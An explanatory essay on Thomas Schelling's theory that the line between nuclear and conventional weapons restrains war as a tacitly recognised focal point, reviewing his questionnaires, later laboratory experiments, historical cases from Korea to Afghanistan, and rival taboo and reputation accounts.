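# Thomas Schelling on the line between conventional and nuclear weapons

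## Limited war, tacit bargaining and focal points

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist and one of the most influential writers on nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons (those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological) restrains war because both sides recognize it and each expects the other to recognize it. Unusually for an argument about nuclear weapons, this one does not depend on how much damage they do. Schelling returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and in his 2005 Nobel lecture.

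That feature made it an answer to a puzzle of the late 1950s. The bombs of 1945 had destroyed cities, and nobody was likely to confuse them with ordinary explosives. Weapon designers then produced tactical nuclear weapons, which were meant for use against forces on or near a battlefield and often had low explosive yields. The effects of the smallest overlapped with those of large conventional weapons, and some planners saw no reason to treat the two differently. The puzzle was why it should matter which kind a commander used to destroy a bridge, if either would destroy it with about the same damage to everything nearby.

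*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes Schelling as a macroeconomist who spent the 1940s building models of national income and took up nuclear strategy only in the late 1950s, while on the faculty at Yale. His articles on bargaining from 1956 and 1957 caught the attention of analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with Air Force funding, and RAND invited him for the summer of 1957. The second article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), shares its title with the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that is most relevant here. Wilson reports that Schelling was perplexed when the 2005 Nobel committee honored him for "game-theory analysis", because he had published the two works it stressed most before he knew any game theory.

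### War as a bargain

In a limited war, both sides choose not to use some of their means or attack some of the targets and territory within reach. Schelling treated such a war as bargaining. Pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. In other wars, both sides lose if the destruction continues, so they share an interest in limiting it even while they fight over everything else. He compared this to a strike, which a union does not win by bankrupting the employer. The idea was less obvious then than it may seem now. In a 1980 preface, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defense minister, who confessed that until he read the book he had not understood that a single conflict could have this mixed structure.

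To hold back, adversaries need limits that both sides recognize in some way. Ordinary negotiation is a poor way to agree on them, because communication between enemies is difficult once fighting starts and a government may fear that an offer to talk will look like eagerness to quit. It may also prefer to leave the other side frightened of what comes next. So the adversaries fall back on tacit bargaining, reaching an understanding through actions and shared expectations with little or no explicit communication. Occupying or leaving a strategic position can be a move in such a bargain.

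### How a focal point works

To explain how people can agree without talking, Schelling began with a case in which they want the same thing. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not arranged where to meet. He cannot just predict where she will go, because she is trying to go wherever he will go, which depends on where he thinks she thinks he will go. These guesses never end, so reasoning alone cannot settle where to meet. The couple need something in their surroundings that both will notice and that each will expect the other to notice.

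An option of this kind is a focal point. Expectations converge on it because each person expects the others to notice it too. Its salience, the prominence that makes it stand out from the alternatives, can come from symmetry, geometry, precedent or what the parties know about each other. Schelling thought that finding a focal point took imagination more than logic. The option need not be better than its rivals in any other way. It works because each person can use it to settle "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

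A focal point must also be unique as well as prominent. The couple cannot count on meeting at the lost-and-found desk if the store has several. Schelling tested this by asking people where they would go to meet a partner if the two had parachuted separately into the area shown on a map. One map had a single house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house, so any two of them would have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. When he reversed the map, with many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. If a map has three equally prominent houses, two people who each go to a house because houses stand out most have only one chance in three of meeting.

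In war, unlike in the department store, the parties want different outcomes. Suppose the parachutists dislike walking. Each would like to meet close to where he landed, but neither can propose a place, so they have to settle for the obvious spot, which favors whoever landed nearer to it. The other accepts it because the alternative is not meeting at all. In one version of the problem, only one player knew where the other was. Virtually all the informed players walked the whole way, while most of the uninformed ones stayed where they were.

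### What the questionnaires found

Schelling put a series of such problems to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In one, two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails, and they win money only if their choices match. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, while a match on tails reverses the prizes. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although a match on tails would have paid B more.

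In the problem closest to war, two commanders must each send troops to occupy a line on a map, without communicating. Each wants as much territory as possible but also wants to avoid a clash, which happens if the lines overlap or leave any appreciable gap. The map had a river, and 14 of the 22 people on one side drew their line exactly along it. So did 16 of the 23 on the other side, based on Schelling's count of 15 dissenters in all. Those 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings between dissenters on opposite sides matched.

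The table shows the share of matches when his respondents are paired at random, alongside the share expected by chance. For heads or tails with unequal prizes, for example, the share of matches is (16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22), or about 58%.

| Problem | Answers | Matches in random pairing | Matches by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails, same prize for both | 36 of 42 chose heads | 75% | 50% |
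| Heads or tails, unequal prizes | 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads | 58% | 50% |
| Three players order the letters A, B, C; first letter's owner gets most | 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 wrote ABC | 55% | 3% |
| Two commanders and the river | 14 of 22 and 16 of 23 followed the river | 44% | almost none |

Salience helps little when there are only two options, because random choices would match nearly as often. It helps most when the options form a continuum, such as possible lines on a map, because random choices would almost never match. Most real limits on war are closer to the second case. Still, at a 44% match rate, more than half of the pairs would have fought, though each person had only one move.

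The heads-or-tails figures also show why the side a focal point disfavors has reason to accept it. Given what the A's did, a B who chose heads could expect about $1.45, and a B who chose tails about 82 cents. Yet the B's as a group averaged only $1.25, the same as if everyone had played at random, while the A's averaged $1.66, so nearly all the gain from coordination went to the A's.

Schelling thought the same mechanism worked even when the parties could talk. In most negotiations, there is a range of outcomes that each side would accept rather than have no agreement. Each suspects this of the other, so neither has an obvious reason to stop conceding at any particular point. A conspicuous point provides that reason. Troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to expect a stand there. If they give up the river, the enemy will have no reason to expect a stand at any later position and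 will assume it can push them further.

### Do focal points survive a conflict of interest?

The main experimental objection is that focal points often fail to coordinate players whose interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels often produced coordination when payoffs were equal but lost much of their effect when payoffs became even slightly unequal. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) give the figures in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey of this literature. Players chose between options labeled X and Y. When matching on either option paid each player $5, 76% chose X, enough for two random players to match 64% of the time. The experimenters then made the payoffs unequal, so that one player got $5 and the other got more, and each player preferred a different option. With a difference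 of only ten cents, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% that tossing coins would produce. With differences of $1 and $5, it was 46% and 47%.

Schelling's own data offer some evidence of the same thing. His respondents would have matched on heads or tails 75% of the time when the prizes were the same and 58% of the time when they were not. He was encouraged that the second figure was better than chance, but it was also 17 points lower than the first.

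The stakes in these experiments were trivial, and people facing a serious loss might look harder for common ground. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested part of this objection in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*. In their experiment, 288 students each made a single choice between A and B, for payoffs of around 50 pence, £5 or £15. When the payoffs were equal, the expected matching rate was 75% at the lowest stakes, 72% at the middle ones and 96% at the highest. When they were unequal (£5 and £6, for instance, or £15 and £18), the rate was about 50% at all three levels.

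Other experiments support Schelling more strongly, and their setup is closer to the situation of his commanders. In the "bargaining table" games that Isoni and colleagues review, two players each have a base on a grid and claim discs worth money. If both claim the same disc, neither gets anything. The layout suggests that each player take the nearer disc, though distance doesn't matter under the rules. When the two discs were worth 6 and 5, players earned 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when the layout suggested no division. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37% and 35%. So a spatial cue can help players coordinate when their interests conflict modestly, but fail to help when the conflict is severe. The same review covers a variant in which one player always does better than the other but both are indifferent between the possible agreements. Players agreed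 more often in this variant than in games where each wanted a different agreement, which suggests that conflicting preferences hinder agreement more than inequality itself does.

Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, found that making labels more salient improved coordination when the degree of conflict was constant, but not when the outcomes differed in how unequal and how efficient they were. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, again found that players claimed near discs more often than far ones, but also that some players did not take the advantage the layout gave them.

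### From the laboratory to war

The objection may still apply to war, even though a clash between armies is much worse than an unfavorable limit. A large gap between a bad agreement and no agreement does not by itself make people find the agreement. In the ten-cent experiment, giving way cost a player ten cents and failing to match cost $5, fifty times as much, yet coordination still collapsed.

Three other differences seem more important. First, nobody in these experiments could lose anything. Parravano and Poulsen note that people in other coordination games choose very differently once payoffs turn negative, but those games did not test salient labels, so it is still unclear whether the fear of real loss would restore a focal point.

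The second is time. Most of the laboratory players moved once, against a stranger, whereas armies can watch where the other side stops and adjust. Some evidence suggests that a shared history helps players agree. In *Bargaining over endowments produced by joint activity*, Xue, Sitzia and Turocy (2021) had some pairs take turns planning a route together before they bargained over discs. Those pairs agreed more often because they coordinated better on the division that the layout suggested. The study opens with a ceasefire line from 203 BC, when Chu and Han, former allies against the Qin dynasty, divided their territory along the Hong Canal. But the route-planning was cooperative, whereas adversaries in a war may mostly have a history of harming each other.

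Communication is rarely cut off completely. Isoni and colleagues describe an older experiment in which letting one player send a single non-binding message raised play of that player's preferred outcome from 19% to 96%. Two-way communication had less clear results. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) reports on bargaining games with a 90-second clock, in which many pairs both claimed the most valuable disc until one player backed down just before time ran out. In one lopsided layout, the favored player still earned 10% more on average. Robert Sugden, one of the experimenters, suggested that American inaction over Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet retreat over Cuba in 1962 may have reflected a tacit agreement to concede in each other's sphere of influence. That is possible, but fear of a larger war would explain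 both cases without any focal point.

The laboratory result with discs worth 10 and 1 is probably the most difficult for Schelling's argument. If a limit leaves one side with most of what the war is about, the other side has a strong reason to test it, however conspicuous the limit is.

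## Why the limit had to be none at all

Schelling applied this theory to nuclear weapons in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He conceded that, with small battlefield weapons available, the technical case for treating nuclear weapons as special in a limited war had nearly disappeared. He also set aside the worldwide revulsion against them, which he accepted as a political fact. But he rejected the assumption made by people who called a small nuclear weapon "just another weapon", that if its effects were not distinctive, nothing else about it could matter to limiting war.

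He did not number his premises, but the argument runs like this:

1. Both sides in a limited war want some limit, because a war without any would be worse for each of them.
2. They have to find it largely without talking, by maneuver and by watching each other.
3. A limit found in this way has to differ in kind from its alternatives. If it is one point on a continuous scale, neither side can be confident that the other has picked the same point.
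4. Nuclear weapons vary continuously in size, range, means of delivery and possible targets, so no particular amount of use stands out.
5. "None" does stand out, which makes it the most plausible limit for both sides to settle on.

The other camp's best evidence also supports the fourth premise. Small, versatile weapons seemed to blur the line between nuclear and conventional, but they also filled in whatever gaps had existed between one nuclear use and another, and so removed the places where a partial limit might have settled. The conclusion is only comparative, though. Only the first premise rules out "no limits at all", which is just as simple as "none".

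Schelling (1966) made the same case in *Arms and Influence*. "No nuclears" is unambiguous, but "some nuclears" raises questions. If ten are acceptable, why not eleven, or a hundred? If armies may use them only against troops in the field, how close to a village can one fall? If only in desperate situations, how desperate? A bridge over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, might look like a unique target, but a second target nearly as good would soon turn up, and then a third. He added that a government can enforce a ban on its own forces more easily than a rule about targets, which troops may ignore or misjudge in the heat of battle, and that everyone will notice a violation of the ban. These advantages would favor "none" even if the two sides could talk freely.

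### Where a limit gets its authority

Schelling argued that a government would obey a limit, rather than merely recognize it, because the limit's authority "is in the expectations themselves". Expectations need something distinctive to converge on, so a physical, legal or moral difference usually has to exist at the start. After that, the risk of the enemy's response restrains the government, and the enemy has to consider what it would be tacitly accepting if it let a violation pass.

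Schelling's main comparison was with national borders. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border differed little from the land a hundred miles south of it. Borders have a legal status that the line around nuclear weapons lacks, but no law obliged the Soviet Union to treat a shallow incursion as a dramatic change in a war, and China would not have lost any legal right by merely resisting if American troops had crossed the Yalu. Schelling thought a border was compelling because there was usually no other plausible place to stop. If Western troops crossed into the Soviet Union, neither side could name where they would stop next. A Soviet government that let the crossing pass would be admitting that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war.

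He said the same about nationality. The United States gave French forces in Indochina a great deal of equipment but no manpower, and gave the Greek army equipment, leadership and advice in its war against guerrillas but no combat troops. An economist could object that equipment and manpower are interchangeable in a campaign. Schelling found this objection as persuasive as the claim that a small nuclear weapon is a form of artillery. A government can show that it intends to stay out of a ground war by sending no troops, but if it sends some, it is much harder to show how many more will follow.

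On this account, the lack of good alternatives also strengthens a limit. A government that breaks a limit may end up with a worse one or none. It also weakens the limits it has not broken, because it has given the enemy evidence that nobody can take them for granted.

### Gas and Korea

One of Schelling's two recent examples was poison gas, which the European adversaries in the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. They could have arrived at many other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces or only after a warning. Some might have made sense, and some would have been more impartial, but "no gas" was almost the only rule each side could expect the other to guess. All the European participants had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons. Schelling thought this did not explain much by itself, since it only gave them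 an agreement they could keep if they chose, with reciprocal use as the penalty.

Armies may simply have held back from gas because it was seldom worth the trouble, as a commenter argues on Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of excerpts from *Arms and Influence*. The commenter cites a Soviet artillery manual of the 1930s, according to which the main use of gas was to make enemy gunners work in masks. Gas also depended on the weather, and a commander who could request one more crate of shells would ask for high explosive. A blog comment is not much of an authority, but this one identifies a real weakness in the example. If nobody badly wanted to use gas, its absence is poor evidence that the limit was strong. Japan's use of gas in China, which could not reply in kind, also suggests that fear of retaliation restrained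 armies more than the simplicity of "no gas" did.

Korea is a better case because both sides gave up military advantages by holding back. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu or use nuclear weapons. The other side did not attack American bases in Japan, the vital port of Pusan or, except with shore batteries, American ships at sea. Within those limits, the fire was comparable in density to that of the world wars. Schelling cites Morton Halperin's finding that China would have bombed the South from bases in North Korea but not from its own, and United Nations air attacks kept the North Korean bases mostly out of action.

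Geography helped make limits recognizable. Schelling imagined an enemy commander sticking a pin in a map wherever a bomb had fallen. The commander could see the rule if every pin were south of a river, but if the rule were an irregular line that someone had drawn on a different map, he would see only a puzzling pattern. The thirty-eighth parallel was not a physical feature, but it was on everybody's map. Pusan became a sanctuary more or less by accident. Early in the war, the North Koreans may have been too busy winning on the ground to spare aircraft to attack it. As the weeks passed, the Americans came to rely on its safety and unloaded ships at night with the lights on, so an air raid would have broken an expectation that nobody had planned.

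Schelling thought the only rule about a weapon's size or target obvious enough to go without saying was "no size, on any target". He wrote that the non-use of gas and nuclear weapons was more persuasive evidence that war could be limited than anything in his theory. The theory offered a better idea of where to look for the terms of a limit, but no estimate of how likely the two sides were to find them.

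### A prize for writing down the same limit

Schelling proposed an exercise to give words like "simple" and "obvious" a definite meaning. Several people, separately and without prior arrangement, each write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may go into any level of detail about the size of the weapons, who may use them, how often, on what targets, and with or without warning. They may also write "no limits at all" or "no atomic weapons at all". They win a prize only if everyone writes the same thing, however sensible their proposals are.

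Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, discrete limits would find partners and that those who chose anything else would find few or none. He reported no results in the appendix. In 1966, he invited readers to try a version with a partner and said only that the results were "usually suggestive".

Schelling did not claim that the exercise proves which limits would be stable. It is useful because it lets one count how many people find a limit salient, as his questionnaires had done with maps and coins. His caution is justified because everyone in the exercise wants the same prize and does not care which limit wins it, and laboratory players coordinate best under that condition. Governments at war do care, because a ban on nuclear weapons favors the side with the stronger conventional forces, and a rule that allowed a few of them might favor the other. The exercise also ends once the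 answers are in, but a wartime limit must survive every later occasion on which someone would gain by breaking it.

### Two bargains at once

Schelling argued that the adversaries in any limited war bargain over both the outcome and the rules of the fighting. The rules normally get little attention, but the first use of a nuclear weapon would make them a main concern.

Schelling's example was Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. In the ordinary military view, the United States should use nuclear weapons to defend it only if necessary, and in whatever way would best save the island. Schelling thought that if the American government did use them, it should care much less about Quemoy than about the character of the nuclear exchange, the precedents it set and the role each side came out with. The Chinese and the Soviets would think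 along the same lines. In deciding whether to reply with nuclear weapons, they would care less about the effect on the invasion than about avoiding a submissive role, and would demand something like parity, if not dominance. He compared this to a boy who pulls a switchblade on his teacher during an argument, so that the teacher has to think mostly about how to respond to the knife instead of what they were arguing about.

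A nuclear strike could therefore achieve its military aim but still fail as a move in the bargaining over the war's rules. The enemy might also reply in a way that made no tactical sense, so planners could not predict its response from the military balance alone. *Arms and Influence* draws a related distinction between tactical and diplomatic responses. Schelling considered China's entry into the Korean War mainly tactical, because China needed to stop the Americans from conquering the whole peninsula. He considered the American air raids on North Vietnamese ports in August 1964, after reported torpedo-boat attacks on American destroyers, almost purely diplomatic. The raids did modest damage, but their targets and timing made it clear that they were a response to the reported attacks.

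Schelling added that unless the United States was ready for a decisive showdown, it would have to accept limited aims in the second bargain too, and settle for less than full control over how both sides would use nuclear weapons in later wars. The RAND strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, was more hopeful about the immediate effect, suggesting that using tactical nuclear weapons might often check a war's expansion.

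### Limits short of none

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Explosive yields form a continuum, but some restrictions on nuclear weapons, such as "only at sea," are not a matter of degree. Schelling used the shoreline as a model of an unambiguous boundary. He also accepted that a sustained argument over whether nuclear use at sea differs from use on land might create or sharpen that distinction, even if nobody intended it to.

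So a sea limit could probably pass his test of salience, but it would have other problems. The United States relied on aircraft carriers that its adversaries could not match with carriers of their own, and Schelling expected those adversaries to attack the carriers. A rule that allowed nuclear weapons only at sea would therefore expose American forces more than Soviet ones. Carriers also launch raids against land, and a navy losing ships to nuclear attack would be under heavy pressure to strike the ports and airfields the attackers came from.

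A rule allowing nuclear weapons "only on one's own territory" is sharper than "only in defense" because it relies on a salient line, the border. Schelling had listed offensive versus defensive use among the answers people might write down in his exercise, but evidently did not expect many people to match on it. The territorial rule works badly when the war is about whose territory it is, as it was in Korea and would have been on Quemoy. In an alliance, "one's own" would have to include the land of allies, who might not want the weapons used there. The rule also allows the defender a weapon that it denies to the invader, so the invader has little reason to accept it.

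Schelling thought a war might also stay limited after nuclear weapons had been used. By 1966, he was willing to imagine an American strike on Soviet airfields near Iran, using small nuclear warheads away from cities, in a war that had spread from Iran. He called it risky but denied that it had to mean all-out war. He also took seriously American defense secretary Robert McNamara's 1962 proposal that even a major nuclear war might spare cities. Announcing such a limit can work even if the other side doesn't reply. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a parachutist idly remarking, before anything goes wrong, that if he ever had to meet somebody down there he would head for the highest hill. His companion may think this stupid, but if the plane fails he will go to the hill, because it is the only proposal either of them has heard.

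"None" is thus not the only possible focal point, even on Schelling's own account, but it needs the least preparation. The first line holds partly because both sides fear that there is no other limit beyond it, so any fallback they can both see makes a first use less frightening. Schelling saw that the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits for this reason, since Americans would be less likely to start a nuclear war if they doubted it could stay limited. The official Soviet position was that no nuclear war could be limited. He doubted that this settled what Soviet leaders believed, but he thought the belief could help make itself true. If everyone expects rapid escalation after the first weapon is used, they will be more reluctant to use one, but also quicker to escalate if someone does.

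### When respecting the limit means losing

Schelling's answer to the problem raised by the lopsided laboratory games was that a government may accept a limited defeat rather than break the rules. It cannot be sure, he argued, that the two sides will find new rules in time to stop the war from widening.

He gave no formula, but the reasoning implies a simple one. Let *L* be the harm from losing within the limit, *C* the harm from an unlimited war and *p* the chance that breaking the limit leads to one. Even if breaking it would otherwise rescue the losing side completely, it does more harm on average than accepting defeat when *pC* is greater than *L*, or when *p* is greater than *L/C*. If an unlimited war would be fifty times as bad as the local defeat, any risk above 2% is too high. If defeat means the end of the state, *L* is close to *C*, and only a near-certainty of disaster would make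 restraint worthwhile. The argument for restraint is therefore much stronger in a war over a distant ally than in a war of survival.

Korea offers mixed evidence. "No Chinese" was as clear a limit as "no nuclears", and Schelling used the two in the same way. China broke it when North Korea was close to total defeat, yet the limits on nuclear weapons and on bombing across the Yalu survived. Their survival is encouraging for anyone who wants wars to stay limited, but it is awkward for the theory, under which a losing side should hold back partly for fear that breaking one limit will bring down the others.

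In a 2008 preface, Schelling was most impressed that the Soviet Union had fought and lost a long war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. The case fits his argument but is not a severe test, since the defeat did not threaten the Soviet Union's territory. Crisis games offer a little more evidence. A participant in early American games told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to devise situations that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war, but over many games the players rarely came close to using any nuclear weapon. They were not facing a real defeat, but a nuclear strike would have had no real consequences for them either.

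Schelling did not think salience would always restrain a desperate government. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria excerpts, he wrote that limited nuclear exchanges "may suddenly look realistic" to a leader whose familiar alternatives are all-out war and a large-scale local defeat. He also saw that under a rule confining nuclear weapons to military targets, the winning side might choose targets that spared civilians, while the losing side could choose ones that killed a great many and still call them tactical. A ban on all nuclear weapons leaves much less room for such evasion.

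## How non-use became a tradition

Schelling thought the limit on nuclear weapons carried over from one war to the next, so adversaries did not have to find it again each time. People sometimes asked why nobody bans bows and arrows, since they kill and maim too. In Appendix A, Schelling answered that everyone expects armies to use bows and arrows when it suits them, whereas by 1960 both sides expected that nuclear weapons might go unused even where they offered a tactical advantage.

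On Schelling's account, each war fought without nuclear weapons strengthens the expectation that the next one will be too. When a government has a reason to use them but holds back, others see it, and the government knows they have seen it. A war in which no government was tempted to use them adds little to the expectation. As the expectation grows, a first use would be more of a shock, and the enemy would be more likely to read it as a rejection of limits in general. That risk gives governments more reason to hold back again.

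### From Korea to Afghanistan

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) traced this history from the Korean War. In the summer of 1950, American and South Korean troops held only a perimeter around Pusan and seemed in danger of losing it. The landing at Inchon rescued them, but Chinese armies then entered the war, and the fighting continued until 1953. In December 1950, after the Chinese attack, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with President Truman not to use nuclear weapons. (The lecture mistakenly places this visit before Inchon.) Schelling did not recall Americans worrying much at the time about spoiling a future tradition. So the tradition can't explain the restraint in Korea, though that restraint set a precedent for later governments.

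Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to erase the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In February 1953, he told the National Security Council that the government should "break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. That October, he said the government must somehow remove the "taboo" on using them. Weeks later, Eisenhower approved a policy paper that described nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy, the president said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

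Schelling took these statements from a history by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, and agreed with him that the last one was more exhortation than policy. Dulles is a good witness that the inhibition existed by 1953, because he disliked it and had no reason to invent it.

Schelling suspected that Dulles saw Quemoy as a superb chance to end the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Firing short-range nuclear weapons at an invasion fleet, or at beaches without civilians, might have won the approval of European allies and shown that such weapons could be used like bullets. But China did not invade. Schelling thought the taboo would have become permanent if China had conquered Taiwan while the Americans left their nuclear artillery there unused.

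By September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson was defending the distinction. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said, adding that no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years" and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. The 19 years especially struck Schelling. He took Johnson to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment over that time, which a single use could destroy. Johnson was running against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to give NATO commanders more freedom to use tactical nuclear weapons, so the speech is not a frank account of his motives. It does suggest that he expected voters to find the argument persuasive.

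By the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Johnson's nineteen years without nuclear use had become thirty-four. Schelling had never read or heard any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat there, and he concluded that nobody would even have thought of it. Public silence is weak evidence of what Soviet planners considered, but it does show a change since 1950, when people openly discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea, including in the British parliament.

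### Strengthening and eroding the line

Schelling thought governments could strengthen or erode the line by what they said and did, but could not easily destroy it. The Eisenhower administration told its NATO allies that nuclear weapons had in effect become conventional, but Schelling remarked that "saying so cannot make it so".

In 1960, Schelling also explained that a government wanting to be free to use nuclear weapons should wear down the distinction between them and conventional weapons in advance, so that the enemy would not mistake a first use for a rejection of all limits. It might use "nuclear dynamite" to move earth, especially in poor countries, or explode real weapons in friendly countries to train their troops to survive them. He left the choice open in that passage, saying it depended on whether the government considered the line a useful restraint or a nuisance. By 2005, he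 was calling the tradition an asset to be treasured.

Planners proposed peaceful nuclear explosions to dig harbors, river beds in northern Russia and a canal to carry Nile water. According to Schelling, the decisive objection was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s, others proposed setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to produce steam for generating electricity. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without bothering to argue against it.

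The history of peaceful nuclear explosions suggests that the line was stronger than these critics feared. The United States carried out 27 of them between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred, yet neither country later used nuclear weapons in war. But most of these explosions took place on the two countries' own territory, so they were a milder test than the one Schelling had described.

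The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon designed to kill with radiation while causing comparatively little blast damage. Its opponents argued that, because it seemed less destructive, commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this would blur the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. Schelling called the argument valid "whether or not it deserved to be decisive". If a war did go nuclear, a less destructive weapon might spare many people nearby, so giving it up to protect the firebreak could leave those people in greater danger.

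Governments can also strengthen the line through agreements that don't cover the use of nuclear weapons. In 1960, Schelling thought that suspending nuclear tests would help, and that even discussing a suspension extensively might. Decades later, he could think of no better argument for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate had rejected in 1999, than the symbolic effect of nearly 200 countries ratifying it. He had not heard either side in the debate mention this effect. He also thought both blocs could support the line, without admitting it, by investing in conventional forces.

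### What a first use would do

In Appendix A, Schelling concluded that the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in limited war might disappear the first time someone used them, so a government that broke the limit in one war could not count on it in the next. He also suggested that some sanctuaries, perhaps including naval vessels, might turn out to have been by-products of the assumed nuclear ban. In his 1980 preface, he was thankful that the appendix was not out of date, since he had written it on the premise that nobody had used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki.

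Schelling was less certain in his Nobel lecture. If Truman had used nuclear weapons against the Chinese in Korea, he asked, would Nixon in 1970 have been as impressed by nineteen years of non-use as Johnson was in 1964? If Nixon had used even a few in Vietnam, would the Soviet Union still have refrained from using them in Afghanistan, Britain in the Falklands or Israel in 1973? He answered that nobody knows. The weapons might have come to seem effective, even merciful, especially against an enemy that had none. Or a repeat of the horror of Hiroshima might have revived the taboo and made it stronger.

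Schelling thought much might depend on how carefully the user confined the weapons to military targets or to defense. This implies that a careful and successful strike that killed few civilians could damage the tradition more than an atrocity would, because it would give other governments an example worth copying.

The history of poison gas offers some support for the more hopeful possibility. Armies used gas on an enormous scale in the First World War but showed restraint in the Second. A limit can therefore emerge after heavy use, although this one took two decades and a peace settlement. Someone planning a single limited nuclear strike would need the limit to be restored during the same war, which would be much harder.

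### Convention, taboo or reputation

Schelling used "taboo", "convention", "tradition" and "curse" almost interchangeably. In the lecture, he quoted the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who hoped that Hiroshima was acquiring something like religious force. But his theory requires leaders only to care how the enemy would respond and what both sides would expect in later wars, not to feel horror.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argued that leaders have come to see using nuclear weapons as wrong, and that this affects what they are willing to consider. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), put more emphasis on reputation, arguing that governments weigh the military gain from using the weapons against the damage to their standing with allies, neutral countries and their own public.

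These accounts make different predictions. If Schelling is right, leaders should be wary of even a tiny nuclear explosion that harms nobody, because it would still break the line. Once an enemy has broken it, they should lose much of their reason for restraint. If Tannenwald is right that the taboo is moral, leaders should hold back even when no enemy could respond and they expect no later war, and someone else's use of nuclear weapons should not make their own acceptable. If leaders hold back to protect their reputation, restraint should weaken when other countries would excuse the act, for example as an answer to a biological attack, or when a government has little reputation left to lose.

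Vietnam is the usual test of the tradition. About 58,000 Americans died in a war that the United States lost to an enemy without nuclear weapons. In 1967, JASON, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the Americans used them, and would do serious harm if the other side obtained some and responded in kind, because American bases were better targets than jungle trails. This reasoning is close to Schelling's, but the first half of it is only a judgment that the weapons would not have helped much.

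Other evidence suggests that concern about reputation discouraged nuclear use. When General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began contingency planning for nuclear use near the besieged base at Khe Sanh in 1968, officials in Washington told him to stop. He later wrote that they feared word would reach the press. Such fear makes sense only if people would have been appalled, so a public taboo may have helped restrain officials indirectly.

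The claim that nuclear use had become unthinkable is harder to defend. In a recorded conversation in 1972, Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb, and Kissinger replied that it would be too much. Vietnam is evidence against the strongest version of the taboo, but we can't use it to choose between the weaker versions and the other two accounts, because most of the reasons for restraint applied at once in that war.

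### What the surveys measure

Researchers have looked for the taboo in survey experiments, mostly with Americans. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told respondents about a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory and varied the chances that a conventional or a nuclear strike would destroy it. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and depended largely on their military usefulness.

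Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a scenario with higher stakes. As War on the Rocks describes it, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members, and an invasion would probably kill 20,000 more. Respondents compared the invasion with one of three air strikes on an Iranian city: a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike killing 2 million, or a conventional strike killing 100,000. Almost half preferred the strike that killed 2 million to the invasion, and 59% would have approved of that strike.

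Newer research is more mixed. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 Americans in January 2023 about attacks on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each respondent judged ten pairs of strikes, which varied at random in weapon type, casualties and chance of success. Casualties mattered most, but the weapon mattered even when the other features were the same, and respondents preferred nuclear weapons least. They picked a nuclear strike over a randomly chosen alternative only 32.7% of the time. When the nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and the non-nuclear one had 65%, they chose the non-nuclear one 76% of the time.

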